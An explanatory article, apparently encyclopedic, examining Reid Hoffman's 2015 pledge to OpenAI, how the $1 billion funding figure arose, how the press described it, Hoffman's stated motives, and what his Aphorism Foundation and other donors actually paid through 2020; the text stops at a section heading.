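# Reid Hoffman's 2015 pledge to OpenAI

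## The December 2015 announcement and the $1 billion figure

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and investor who co-founded LinkedIn, the professional social network. In December 2015 he became one of nine named funders of OpenAI, a new artificial intelligence laboratory. He was then LinkedIn's executive chairman and had been a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock since 2009. His stake in LinkedIn was worth an estimated $2.34 billion when the company went public in 2011, according to the Wikipedia biography *Reid Hoffman*. Two of the other funders, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, were former colleagues from the payments company PayPal. Hoffman says on his podcast, Masters of Scale, that he wanted to start another company of his own when Thiel talked him into joining PayPal. Thiel later invested in LinkedIn, and by 2015 Musk was the head of Tesla and SpaceX.

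OpenAI (2015) introduced itself in a blog post on December 11 as a "non-profit artificial intelligence research company" that would try to advance the technology to benefit humanity as a whole. Its research director was Ilya Sutskever, a machine learning researcher, and its chief technology officer was Greg Brockman, who had held the same post at the payments firm Stripe. Musk and Sam Altman of Y Combinator, a company that backs and trains start-ups, were co-chairs. The founders said they would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. The post mentions no source of income apart from donors.

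A nonprofit has no owners, and it must spend any surplus on its stated purpose rather than pay it out as profit. OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which the founders filed on December 8, contain the usual language: the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". The articles later became an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI over the organization's turn toward profit, and appear in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Musk had doubted the arrangement from the start. In a November 20 email, which OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, he told Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably work better. If Altman had taken the advice, people in Hoffman's position might have bought shares. Since the nonprofit had no shares to sell, the founders wanted a gift from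 Hoffman.

A gift is a completed transfer. Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, told Fortune (2026), "If I donate to an organization, I've given up that money". A pledge, or commitment, is only a statement that money will follow. Until it does, the donor still has the money and the charity cannot spend it. Whether a charity can enforce an unpaid pledge depends on the terms and on state law, and OpenAI published no terms.

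### The funding passage

The passage about money is two sentences long and comes near the end of the launch post. In it OpenAI first listed the people and organizations who "are donating to support OpenAI":

- Altman, Brockman, Musk, Hoffman and Thiel
- Jessica Livingston, also of Y Combinator
- Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm
- Infosys, an Indian information technology company
- YC Research, Y Combinator's nonprofit research arm

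OpenAI wrote, "In total, these funders have committed $1 billion", and added that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this in the next few years". The Future of Life Institute (2015), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, reprinted the passage verbatim the same day.

The post lists nine funders as "donating" without giving individual amounts, and uses "committed" only for the group's $1 billion total. A reader could not tell from it what Hoffman or any other donor had promised, over how many years the billion would arrive, or whether all of it was cash. Some of it could have been computing, since one of the nine funders was Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers. The terms of Amazon's help were still causing trouble in August 2016, when Altman complained to Musk about the company's marketing demands and said he had negotiated a donation of computing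 from Microsoft. Musk replied, according to The Verge's summary of the exchange, that "Gifts are only as good as the T&C".

If OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the $1 billion over several years, it would not need to collect much of it during that time, and a donor could have paid almost nothing and still acted consistently with the announcement.

### From $100 million to $1 billion

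Altman first raised the idea with Musk in May 2015, as a possible "Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator. By October he had $100 million in mind, though what the sum covered is a little unclear. The Verge describes an October email in which Altman suggested starting with a $100 million commitment from Musk and asked for $30 million more over five years. OpenAI (2024), in its March post *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, gives $100 million as the total that Altman and Brockman planned to raise. OpenAI's account seems more likely to be right, because a month later Musk also treated $100 million as the size of the whole venture. Altman was still looking for donors. He hoped to have Bill Gates "locked down next week" and expected Mark Zuckerberg to decline because Facebook had its own AI laboratory. Neither man was on the list of donors announced in December.

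On November 22 Brockman sent Musk an early draft of the announcement. Musk replied that evening that he wanted "a much bigger number than $100M", so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He proposed announcing a $1 billion funding commitment and added, "This is real. I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide." *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, includes the full text of his reply.

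So the figure was first chosen for how it would make the laboratory look beside its rivals. The email contains no budget or tally of promises that adds up to a billion dollars. Musk cared about how the announcement would look to researchers with other offers. On December 8, while he and Altman were trading drafts of the opening paragraphs, he wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was preparing large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed to join. Someone deciding whether to leave a safe job at Google would want to know that the new employer could still pay salaries in three years.

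The billion seems to have been more than a publicity number, though, because Musk wanted to announce it and also offered to make the statement true with his own money. When OpenAI quoted the email in the body of its March 2024 post, it replaced the words "This is real" with an ellipsis. OpenAI was then defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, and the shortened version sounds more like showmanship than the original does.

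Under that offer, Musk's share was $1 billion minus whatever the other eight funders promised. If they had promised $900 million, he would have owed $100 million; if they had promised $50 million, he would have owed $950 million. OpenAI could have published the same sentence in either case, so one cannot infer from the total how much the eight promised together, let alone how much Hoffman promised.

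There is no reason to assume that Hoffman or any other funder pledged an equal share of the $1 billion, which would be about $111 million for each of the nine. A fundraising email that Brockman wrote in 2015 gives two of the actual figures, $10 million for Altman and $100,000 for Brockman himself. If the six remaining funders besides Musk had each matched Altman, the eight funders other than Musk would have pledged $70.1 million in total, and Musk would have had to cover about $930 million. No document contains that breakdown, which only illustrates how small the other pledges could have been.

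The released emails don't rule out that the other donors raised their promises enough to bring the total to $1 billion in the nineteen days between Musk's offer and the launch, but the budget that Altman and Musk settled on soon afterwards makes it unlikely. In an email that The Tech Emails Files dates to February 25, 2016, Altman asked Musk for $20 million a year for three years. According to The Verge's account of the same thread, Musk agreed, Altman was to contribute $10 million a year, and all other donors together $5 million a year. That makes $35 million a year, or $105 million over three years, close to the $100 million of the original plan. Musk and Altman were to provide six sevenths of it. If the others had promised hundreds of millions of dollars, Altman would probably have counted on them for more.

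The February plan suggests the size of donation Altman had in mind for donors like Hoffman. It doesn't set an upper limit on Hoffman's pledge, because The Verge's summary of the plan doesn't name him, the plan covers three years of costs, and he could have promised money for later.

### How Hoffman became a donor

The main source for Hoffman's recruitment is his own account. In a 2023 podcast interview, Newcomer's *This Kicked Off With a Dinner With Elon Musk Years Ago*, he recalled that he and Musk used to have dinner about once a quarter, and that at one of these, roughly a decade earlier, Musk told him to get involved in AI again (he had studied it as an undergraduate). Hoffman then met with the heads of the large AI laboratories. OpenAI came later, "in conversations with Sam and Elon". His condition for participating concerned Musk's choice of words about AI. In the interview, he did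 not date these conversations or mention an amount of money.

In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, Musk's biographer Isaacson (2023) places Hoffman in the same discussions at an earlier stage. After Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Google co-founder Larry Page agreed to set up a safety council with Musk as a member. Hoffman attended its only meeting, at SpaceX. Musk thought the council was worthless and began to hold his own dinners on how to counter Google. Isaacson traces the decision to found OpenAI to a small dinner in Palo Alto and mentions only Musk and Altman in connection with it.

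The court exhibits contain little about Hoffman's pledge. In June 2015 Altman proposed five people to govern the laboratory: himself, Musk, Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Hoffman was not among them, and he neither sent nor received any email in the 2015 threads in the compilation of emails. In The Verge's list of exhibits, as it stood on May 1, 2026, his name appears once, in an April 2018 email about financing the for-profit arm, a separate transaction from his pledge. None of the summaries in that list includes a sum that Hoffman promised in 2015. This is weak evidence about whether he named one, because the lawyers on both sides chose exhibits for a dispute about Musk's money and Altman's conduct and had little reason to look for records of Hoffman's contribution.

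The best contemporary evidence of Hoffman's involvement emerged a few days later, in the second week of the trial. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the jury an email in which Brockman had asked Marissa Mayer, then the chief executive of Yahoo, for a donation. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) reports that Brockman mentioned Musk, Hoffman and Thiel as donors, and The Verge's live coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, adds Livingston. This is the email with the figures for Altman and Brockman, but neither report has a figure for Hoffman. His name itself was evidently useful in encouraging another technology executive to give.

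Neither report dates the email more precisely than 2015, but the laboratory's name helps narrow the date. Sherwood News reports that it was still called YC Research when Brockman wrote to Mayer. On November 22 Brockman was asking Musk for ideas for a new name, and by December 11 the laboratory was called OpenAI. Brockman was therefore probably citing Hoffman as a donor at about the time Musk proposed the $1 billion figure, and perhaps before it. If it was before, Hoffman agreed to support a venture whose founders were trying to raise $100 million, and the later, larger figure did not require him to promise more.

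The Mayer email also matters because Brockman wrote in it, "I'm personally donating $100,000", and never paid. When Molo asked him whether he had lied, Brockman disputed that description. But he had used the present tense for money he had not yet given, and OpenAI used the same verb and tense for all nine funders in December. "Are donating" is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone had paid. Hoffman, unlike Brockman, did later pay.

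### How "committed" became "donated"

A Fortune report blurred the distinction between committed and donated money the same day. Altman had told Musk that the news would go out at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time, or 4:30 p.m. in New York. At 6:24 p.m. New York time, Fortune published *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, in which Higginbotham (2015) cited the announcement and wrote that OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of "the $1 billion donated". The announcement used the word "committed" there. Her opening sentence had the backers joining forces to "invest" the billion, which differs from both, since an investor expects something back and a nonprofit has no shares to offer.

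Two days later, SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk and others spend $1B on establishing not-for-profit artificial intelligence firm* (2015) went further, reporting that OpenAI had "launched Friday with $1 billion in donations" from Musk, Altman, Thiel, Livingston and Hoffman. It omitted Brockman and the three organizations. If the report were true and the five had given equal amounts, Hoffman would have donated $200 million.

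Fortune itself came closer on December 14, when Lashinsky (2015) wrote in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines* that the backers would spend "up to $1 billion" and would increase the spending slowly. But he also counted Hoffman among the people who started OpenAI, while the launch post lists him only as a funder. Because the headline named Hoffman alongside Musk, readers could easily have assumed that the two men contributed similar amounts.

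A different error appeared a decade later, during the trial. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) says OpenAI announced in 2015 that Musk had committed to give as much as $1 billion. OpenAI's launch post credited that commitment to all nine funders together, so Bloomberg's sentence misdescribes the post, though it is nearly right about who had offered to make up the difference. Musk testified that he had given $38 million in money.

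## Why Hoffman said he gave

No 2015 statement by Hoffman explaining his gift to OpenAI has come to light. The headline of Lashinsky's Fortune article is about why Hoffman and Musk were funding the laboratory, but Lashinsky quotes neither man and takes the explanation from the launch post. The earliest post about artificial intelligence in the archive on Hoffman's website is a June 2016 piece on AI in management. He apparently did not publish his reasons for supporting OpenAI until February 2018.

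OpenAI's 2015 launch post gave a rationale for the whole venture. Brockman and Sutskever, who signed it, argued that research "free from financial obligations" could concentrate on human benefit. They thought human-level AI might do great good or great damage. Since nobody could predict when it would arrive, they wanted a leading laboratory in place that would "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest". Hoffman presumably agreed with this in outline, but the post is poor evidence of why any one donor gave. Musk and Altman had drafted its opening paragraphs mainly to attract researchers, and the same text also had to cover donors such as Amazon's cloud division and an Indian technology company.

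### Statements from 2017 and 2018

In January 2017 Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, helped launch a $27 million fund for the ethics of AI. "There's an urgency to ensure that AI benefits society and minimizes harm," Fortune (2017) quotes Hoffman as saying. He pointed to decisions in areas such as education, health care and criminal justice, where the data and code "can be largely invisible".

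That statement is about AI in general, and the money did not go to OpenAI. It shows the kind of harm he had in mind at the time, such as a court or hospital relying on software that outsiders cannot inspect. That concern alone does not explain why he gave to OpenAI, a laboratory that hoped to build human-level AI. He gave a further reason a year later.

In *OpenAI and AI Futures*, an essay of February 20, 2018, Hoffman argued that universities had sustained AI research for decades, but the most impressive progress now came from a few company laboratories. He liked the people there and counted some as close friends, but he wrote that "All organizations are inevitably beholden to their structure", and a corporation has to attend to its revenue and competitive position. He concluded that society also needed a laboratory with comparable computing power and no shareholders. It could offer tools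 to every company and country, bring competitors together to discuss safety standards, and spend as much on safety as it thought right. He wrote that he funded OpenAI because it was "the key research and development organization outside of the dominant commercial platforms".

He compared this to his more than ten years on the board of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser. Mozilla's nonprofit foundation had owned a revenue-earning company since 2005, so Hoffman was already familiar with this structure when OpenAI adopted a version of it in 2019.

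It is a little unclear how much of the essay concerns the 2015 gift. On the day he published it, OpenAI (2018) announced that Hoffman was "significantly increasing his contribution", that it wanted a broader base of funders, and that Musk was leaving the board. When Hoffman wrote that he was increasing his support, he was explaining the new gift. He clearly referred to 2015 in only one sentence, where he said he had been happy to support OpenAI "since its founding", partly because he was optimistic about the future people could create.

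The essay was also good publicity for a laboratory seeking donors, but it is still the best evidence of his motives because he wrote it almost five years before ChatGPT, when he had no famous success to explain. Hoffman praised OpenAI for having "no worries about revenue over cost models", but that argument no longer held thirteen months later, when OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, in which his foundation invested.

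### Recollections after ChatGPT

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, Hoffman told Newcomer what he had been thinking when he joined. He had concluded that large companies would at first drive the AI revolution because of the computing it required, so he had sought out people such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Yann LeCun of Facebook. Later he told Altman and Musk that they needed to do something "pro humanity" and not just commercial. This account does concern the 2015 gift. It is also close to the argument of his 2018 essay, which makes it more believable, though after publishing that argument he may well remember having held it all along.

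Hoffman said his condition for taking part was that Musk stop saying "robocalypse". He thought the word was catchy and frightening, and he wanted people to see the opportunities in AI. He told this story while Musk was publicly attacking OpenAI, and it makes Hoffman look good, but it fits the optimism of the 2018 essay.

In January 2025 an interviewer for Fortune (2025) called Hoffman one of the earliest investors in OpenAI "as a nonprofit". He answered that "we" had started it as a nonprofit because of its mission. That explains OpenAI's legal form better than it explains his gift. *Reid Hoffman*, a first-person profile on the website Lessie that looks like a copy of his own, also calls him "the earliest investor in OpenAI" in 2015. "Investor" properly describes only his foundation's later stake in the for-profit arm. Hoffman did not give being close to a leading laboratory as a reason,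 though a venture capitalist might still have found it useful.

Altman once suggested a less flattering motive. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes an October 2022 exchange in which he called Hoffman "very motivated by 'collecting' status". Altman was trying to explain why Hoffman, then on OpenAI's board, had co-founded a rival laboratory, Inflection. In the same message, he credited Hoffman with supporting OpenAI when no one else would, referring to help given after the 2015 pledge. Neither remark is about the pledge itself, though a place on a published list of funders beside Musk and Thiel would have appealed to someone who collected status.

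Hoffman's books are about AI in general. *Impromptu* (2023), which he wrote with OpenAI's model GPT-4, surveys what such models might do for education and business. *Superagency* (Hoffman and Beato, 2025) makes an optimistic case for the technology as a whole, and an Associated Press interview about the book, carried by Fortune (2025), covers the same subject. These sources show his outlook, but his general enthusiasm for AI in 2025 does not establish why he gave in 2015.

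### How Hoffman's motives differed from Musk's

Musk's reasons are much better documented, and fear was prominent among them. In a November 2015 email listed by The Verge, he described AI as "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat" and said that "action should follow belief". He proposed naming the laboratory Freemind to convey the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". According to TechCentral.ie, he testified at the 2026 trial that he had wanted to counterbalance Google's dominance.

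Musk and Hoffman both wanted a counterweight to company laboratories. Musk was thinking of Google and distrusted Hassabis, who ran its laboratory. Hoffman was on good terms with the people in these companies but objected to the incentives they worked under. The two donors could therefore disagree about whether OpenAI was succeeding. By December 2018 Musk put its chance of being relevant beside Google at "0%. Not 1%", barring dramatic change, and he considered that failure. Hoffman's essay had asked for OpenAI to be independent and useful to everyone, as well as at the forefront.

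Hoffman and Musk also differed over who should be in charge. Hoffman told his interviewer, Eric Newcomer, that Musk tends to think AI will be good only if Musk controls it, and that the field has a surprising number of "Messiah complexes". Hoffman preferred that ten to fifteen more people share control. Newcomer remarked that this was oligarchy instead of dictatorship. Hoffman disliked the word but accepted that small groups build things. He said that what mattered was whether they answered to a broader group, such as a board, that took its duty seriously.

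### How donors later judged their gifts

Musk came to think that OpenAI had tricked him. In September 2017, during a dispute over control, he refused to keep paying if he was "a fool who is essentially providing free funding" for a start-up. In October 2022, after learning that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion, he called it "a bait and switch". Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad", and reminded Musk that he had turned down an offer of equity. By the time of the trial, Musk alleged that Altman "stole a charity" (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*).

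This complaint has intuitive force because Musk gave money to a charity, and investors now own a large part of the business that grew out of it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he testified, "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," but acknowledged that no contract set terms for his donation. But his own emails weaken the complaint. In December 2016 he told associates at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026.

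Hoffman had given to the same nonprofit but felt no such grievance. In the 2023 interview he said OpenAI was "fundamentally still a 501(C)(3)", the US tax category for charities, because the nonprofit's board still controlled the company beneath it. He accepted the company because competitive AI research needed billions of dollars of computing, while philanthropists generally wrote only "little tiny checks in tech". Hoffman was one of those philanthropists, and he came close to admitting that gifts could not have paid for the independent laboratory he described in 2018.

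Hoffman has continued to support OpenAI. In April 2025, according to Semafor's article *Reid Hoffman*, he said Musk had a "complete lack of credibility" in trying to block OpenAI's restructuring while building a for-profit competitor, xAI. Hoffman also had a financial interest by then, so he was hardly more impartial than Musk. In a 2026 episode of the Masters of Scale podcast, *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*, his interviewer described him as an investor in both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic.

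Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, funded OpenAI later than the founding donors and for a different reason. Open Philanthropy (2017), the grantmaker he funds, described its grant as a way to become closely involved with a leading laboratory and so increase the amount of work on reducing risks from advanced AI. Months later, in September 2017, Musk's aide Shivon Zilis passed on Altman's report that Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, was "irked by the move to for-profit" and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. This account of Karnofsky's view is third-hand and doesn't establish what Moskovitz thought. Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, was still among OpenAI's major donors in 2018, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

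### Whether the gift sped up a race

The case against funding OpenAI at all can start from Hoffman's own premise. A counterweight has to be near the frontier of research, or the companies can ignore it. But when it catches up, its rivals have a reason to hurry, and their progress then pushes it to hurry too. Musk's emails show this pressure inside OpenAI. In December 2016 he worried that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and that OpenAI lacked urgency, and in January 2018 he demanded "immediate and dramatic action". Keeping up cost more than donors would pay, so OpenAI took investors and sold products, and it came to resemble the companies it was supposed to balance. Former OpenAI researchers then founded Anthropic, and Hoffman co-founded Inflection. On this view, the pledge could do harm before anyone paid any of it, because the founders announced $1 billion partly to draw researchers into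 the competition.

Some experts thought OpenAI's promise to share its research made matters worse. In January 2016 Hassabis objected that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous". Two years later Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google and still published its work, it might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance for free. Hoffman was not committed to that kind of openness, at least by 2018, when he wrote that OpenAI was "not about open source development".

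Hoffman answered the larger objection in interviews about AI in general. When Newcomer suggested that people build dangerous technology because they expect someone else to build it anyway, Hoffman preferred to speak of "tech inevitability". He said the competition was global and not even Google could control it, so people should try to steer the technology "at speed, even under competition". As an example of care under competition, he mentioned DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI held back for four months of safety work. He also believed that existing technology could put an AI tutor and an AI doctor on every phone, and that each year of delay would hurt the people who went without. He estimated that replacing every car in the United States with a self-driving one would cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to one or two thousand.

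He rejected a pause in AI development for similar reasons. AIPressRoom's *OpenAI Cofounder Reid Hoffman Gives Sam Altman a Vote of Confidence*, a repost of a December 2023 WIRED report, reports that he called a pause foolish and destructive and described himself as a rational "accelerationist" who knows to slow down for a corner. *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’* (Sternlicht, 2023) also reports that he regarded the risks as speed bumps.

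Hoffman's argument from inevitability works better for 2023 than for 2015, when Musk feared that a single company would have advanced AI to itself. OpenAI helped create the crowded competition that Hoffman later took as given. His point about the harm of delay is stronger, because it holds even if nobody else would have built the technology. But it depends on catastrophe being unlikely. Anyone who shared Musk's view of the danger would willingly wait a few years for the AI doctor, and Hoffman responded to that view with optimism but gave no estimate of the risk.

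A better defense of the 2015 gift, which Hoffman did not offer in these interviews, is that OpenAI could have announced the same $1 billion without him because Musk had offered to make up any shortfall. If one thinks OpenAI did harm, this does not excuse Hoffman's larger contribution in 2018, because by then Musk had suspended his quarterly donations and OpenAI was short of cash.

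## What Hoffman paid, 2016 to 2018

At least some of Hoffman's money reached OpenAI through the Aphorism Foundation, a private foundation that he set up with his wife, Michelle Yee, and runs in San Francisco. The clearest evidence comes from Altman's testimony at the 2026 trial. The Verge's report on the testimony, *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, lists "Aphorism Foundation (Reid Hoffman)" among OpenAI's major donors in 2018.

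The report on Altman's testimony gives no amount for Hoffman. The yearly totals and largest grants of his foundation, Aphorism, limit the possible amount but don't show exactly what it was. The evidence is best for 2018, when a single gift from the foundation could not have exceeded $10 million, or 1% of the announced $1 billion.

### Why a foundation's gifts are visible

A private foundation usually gets its money from one person or family. Each year it files a public tax return, Form 990-PF, that lists the recipient and amount of every grant. OpenAI's nonprofit files the ordinary Form 990. It must name its large donors to the tax authority but can remove their names from the public copy, so its public returns show how much it received in a year but usually not from whom. To trace a particular donor's gifts, one has to start with the donor's own records.

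This works only for what Hoffman gave through Aphorism. If he also wrote personal checks, no public return would connect them to him. The same goes for gifts through a donor-advised fund, a charitable account in which the donor recommends grants and the fund's sponsor makes them in its own name. In a motion asking the court to reject Musk's claims without a trial, OpenAI (2025) explained that the donor takes an immediate tax deduction and in return gives up ownership of the money. One such sponsor, Fidelity Charitable, was also among the major donors of 2018, and its gifts could have come from anyone with an account there. There is no evidence that Hoffman gave this way, but Aphorism's grants are still best treated as the minimum he gave.

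A gift from a foundation also costs the founder less at the time than a personal check does. Hoffman could not take back the money he had put into Aphorism, so when the foundation paid OpenAI, he was choosing which charity would benefit. Aphorism was giving well above the legal minimum for private foundations, generally about 5% of their investment assets each year, so the minimum does not explain the gifts to OpenAI. According to Siviq, a website that republishes data from nonprofit tax returns, the foundation distributed 8.0% of its assets in 2017 and 13.1% in 2018.

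### The detour through YC.org

OpenAI became a corporation in December 2015, but it did not yet have the federal tax exemption that makes gifts to a charity deductible. While its application was pending, it used YC.org, a nonprofit linked to Altman, as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an exempt charity that accepts donations for a project that has no exemption of its own. The donor deducts the gift to the sponsor, which then makes a grant to the project. The law requires the sponsor to control the money until then, so the donor cannot order the sponsor to make the grant.

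The best description of the arrangement concerns Musk's contributions. It comes from Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling in his lawsuit against OpenAI, published on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. According to the ruling, Musk first contributed through YC.org because OpenAI told him to, and YC.org assured him beforehand that it could pass the funds on. He switched to donor-advised funds once OpenAI had its tax exemption.

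Hoffman's foundation, Aphorism, had a further reason to use a sponsor in 2016. A private foundation can give to a recognized public charity with little paperwork. If the recipient lacks that status, the foundation generally has to supervise how it spends the money and report on it to the tax authority. An early gift from Aphorism should therefore appear in its tax return as a grant to YC.org, and a search of the return for "OpenAI" would miss it. The gift can also appear under different years, because Aphorism would report it in the year it paid YC.org and OpenAI would report it in the year the money arrived. Adding the two entries together would count the gift twice.

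OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk "did not make any cash donations to OpenAI", because he had given to YC.org and the funds, which then gave to OpenAI. By that reasoning, money that Hoffman sent through YC.org would not be his donation either. But the argument was about who has the right to sue, and it is a poor guide to who paid for the laboratory. That depends on whether the money arrived. According to FindLaw's text of the order, no party identified a case in which YC.org or a fund had failed to forward Musk's money when directed. YC.org probably treated Hoffman's money the same way.

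### What Aphorism could have paid

At the end of 2015, weeks after the pledge, Aphorism had total assets of $114.7 million, according to *Aphorism Foundation*, ProPublica's summary of the foundation's returns. An equal ninth of the $1 billion, about $111 million, would have used nearly all of that. If Hoffman had promised that much, he would have had to pay most of it with his own money or put much more money into the foundation.

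Two years later this was no longer an obstacle. Aphorism's assets had reached $846.3 million by the end of 2017, probably in large part because Microsoft bought LinkedIn in December 2016. Aphorism's giving also grew. The table shows its total qualifying distributions to all recipients, which is the tax term for spending that counts toward the yearly minimum.

| Year | Aphorism's qualifying distributions | Compared with $1 billion |
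|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $4.9 million | 0.5% |
| 2016 | $23.4 million | 2.3% |
| 2017 | $69.6 million | 7.0% |
| 2018 | $111.0 million | 11.1% |

From 2016 to 2018 the Aphorism Foundation distributed $204.0 million in total, about a fifth of the $1 billion announced for OpenAI. It had many other recipients, so its actual share of the billion was far smaller.

InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles donors and advocacy groups, puts the foundation's 2018 expenses at $56.0 million, about half its qualifying distributions of $111.0 million. A foundation can count certain investments with a charitable purpose toward the minimum it must distribute each year, but it does not record them as expenses because it receives an asset in exchange. Part of the $55 million difference may therefore be investments, so $111.0 million is not a reliable total for Aphorism's gifts.

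Aphorism's 2019 return, in Siviq's data, includes a holding called "SummerSafe (fka OpenAI)", which the foundation valued at $14.6 million at the end of that year. The return also lists OpenAI, LP, the for-profit arm, as a related entity. The holding cannot be a donation, because a donor keeps no stake to value. The $14.6 million should therefore not be counted in what Hoffman gave the nonprofit, and it is not evidence that he kept the 2015 pledge.

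### The size of the 2018 gift

Aphorism's individual grants put a much lower limit on any 2018 grant to OpenAI than its totals do. According to InfluenceWatch, its largest single donation that year was $10 million to Crisis Text Line, a suicide prevention service, so any one grant to OpenAI must have been $10 million or less. (The profile's introduction lists the Obama Foundation's donation as the largest, but the profile's own figure for it is $8.3 million.) Two separate grants could have added up to more than $10 million, though nothing suggests that Aphorism paid that way.

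OpenAI's fundraising for the year is consistent with this. Altman testified that OpenAI had hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and raised slightly less than $50 million. PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018* reports from a court filing that Newell, the head of the video game company Valve, gave $20,008,279. Aphorism and everyone else who gave that year, including at least four other major donors, therefore gave less than $30 million combined.

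Newell's figure appears in a statement of undisputed facts that lists the contributions OpenAI received from people other than Musk between 2016 and 2020. Newell's is the second largest, so any contribution listed for Hoffman is at most about $20 million unless it is the largest. OpenAI's motion also breaks down its donations, but the public version redacts the breakdown after the total for those years, $133.2 million.

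Ten million dollars would be 7.5% of the total OpenAI actually received, which could have made Hoffman an important donor, but only 1% of the $1 billion it announced. These percentages are upper limits for one grant in 2018, not an estimate of his giving over all three years. The limits for 2016 and 2017 are looser because they rest only on the foundation's yearly totals.

Hoffman made at least one larger commitment elsewhere in this period. In 2016 he and Yee announced $20 million for the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a biomedical research center in San Francisco. Aphorism could have given OpenAI at most half that amount in a single 2018 grant. If the foundation paid the full $20 million in 2016, only $3.4 million of that year's distributions went to OpenAI and all other recipients. It may instead have paid over several years. Cause IQ's *Aphorism Foundation* lists a $2 million grant to the Biohub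 in 2022, which could be a late installment or a new gift.

The comparison is only a rough guide to how OpenAI ranked among Hoffman's causes, because the Biohub figure is an announced sum, like the $1 billion, while the OpenAI figure is a limit on a payment. It does show that a $20 million commitment was within the usual range of his philanthropy at the time.

### Keeping a promise or meeting a shortage

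In February 2018, OpenAI announced that Hoffman was increasing his contribution and distinguished him from new donors such as Newell and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, so he was already a donor of some kind before 2018. But "increasing" could refer to money he had paid or money he had promised, and the post doesn't give the old or new amount.

Because the size of Hoffman's 2015 pledge is unknown, any payment in 2018 could have been part of it or a new gift. Suppose, using invented amounts, that he pledged $10 million and had paid $2 million by the end of 2017. If he then paid $3 million in 2018, OpenAI could fairly have said that he was giving more than before, but he would still have been paying what he already owed. If he had pledged only $2 million, the $3 million would have been a new gift.

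The circumstances make a new gift more likely. Musk had stopped his quarterly $5 million payments in 2017, and Altman told the court that OpenAI was then running "on a shoestring". On January 31, 2018, Brockman emailed Musk about raising money. In the email, quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk said Gabe Newell gets 'two thumbs up from me'*, he listed his top suggestions for new board members from among the people he and his colleagues had been "talking to", with Hoffman first. OpenAI announced the larger contribution on February 20, along with a plan to spend more on staff and computing.

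That sequence looks like a new appeal to a friendly donor. OpenAI would have had less reason to announce Hoffman's money alongside that of first-time donors if he had only been paying the next part of an old pledge. But his 2018 money could have been both a response to a new appeal and a payment toward the pledge. A donor with an unpaid pledge is an obvious person to ask when money runs short, and he may pay early or give more than he had planned because the need is clear. The entry in a tax return would look the same in either case.

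## What the founding donors paid together

From 2016 through 2020, OpenAI's nonprofit received $133.2 million in contributions from all donors. That is 13.3% of the $1 billion that the nine founding donors had "committed". The yearly amounts come from the nonprofit's Form 990 returns, as summarized in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million |
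| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million |

Contributions in 2021 and 2022 totaled less than $5,000 combined. Another $5.0 million arrived in 2023, bringing the total through 2024 to $138.2 million. The nonprofit's expenses fell sharply in 2019 because it moved its employees to the new for-profit arm.

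Other published totals are consistent with the tax returns. In March 2024, OpenAI said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. If Musk gave $38 million, as he later testified, the others gave about $95 million of the $133.2 million. Brockman testified in May 2026 that donors had given the nonprofit less than $150 million, according to WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*.

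OpenAI's return for 2018 includes $20 million of revenue that its audited financial statements leave out, according to Siviq. The accountants may simply have assigned a gift to a different year. Without that $20 million, the five-year total would be $113.2 million, but OpenAI used $133.2 million in court.

### The nine donors and the others

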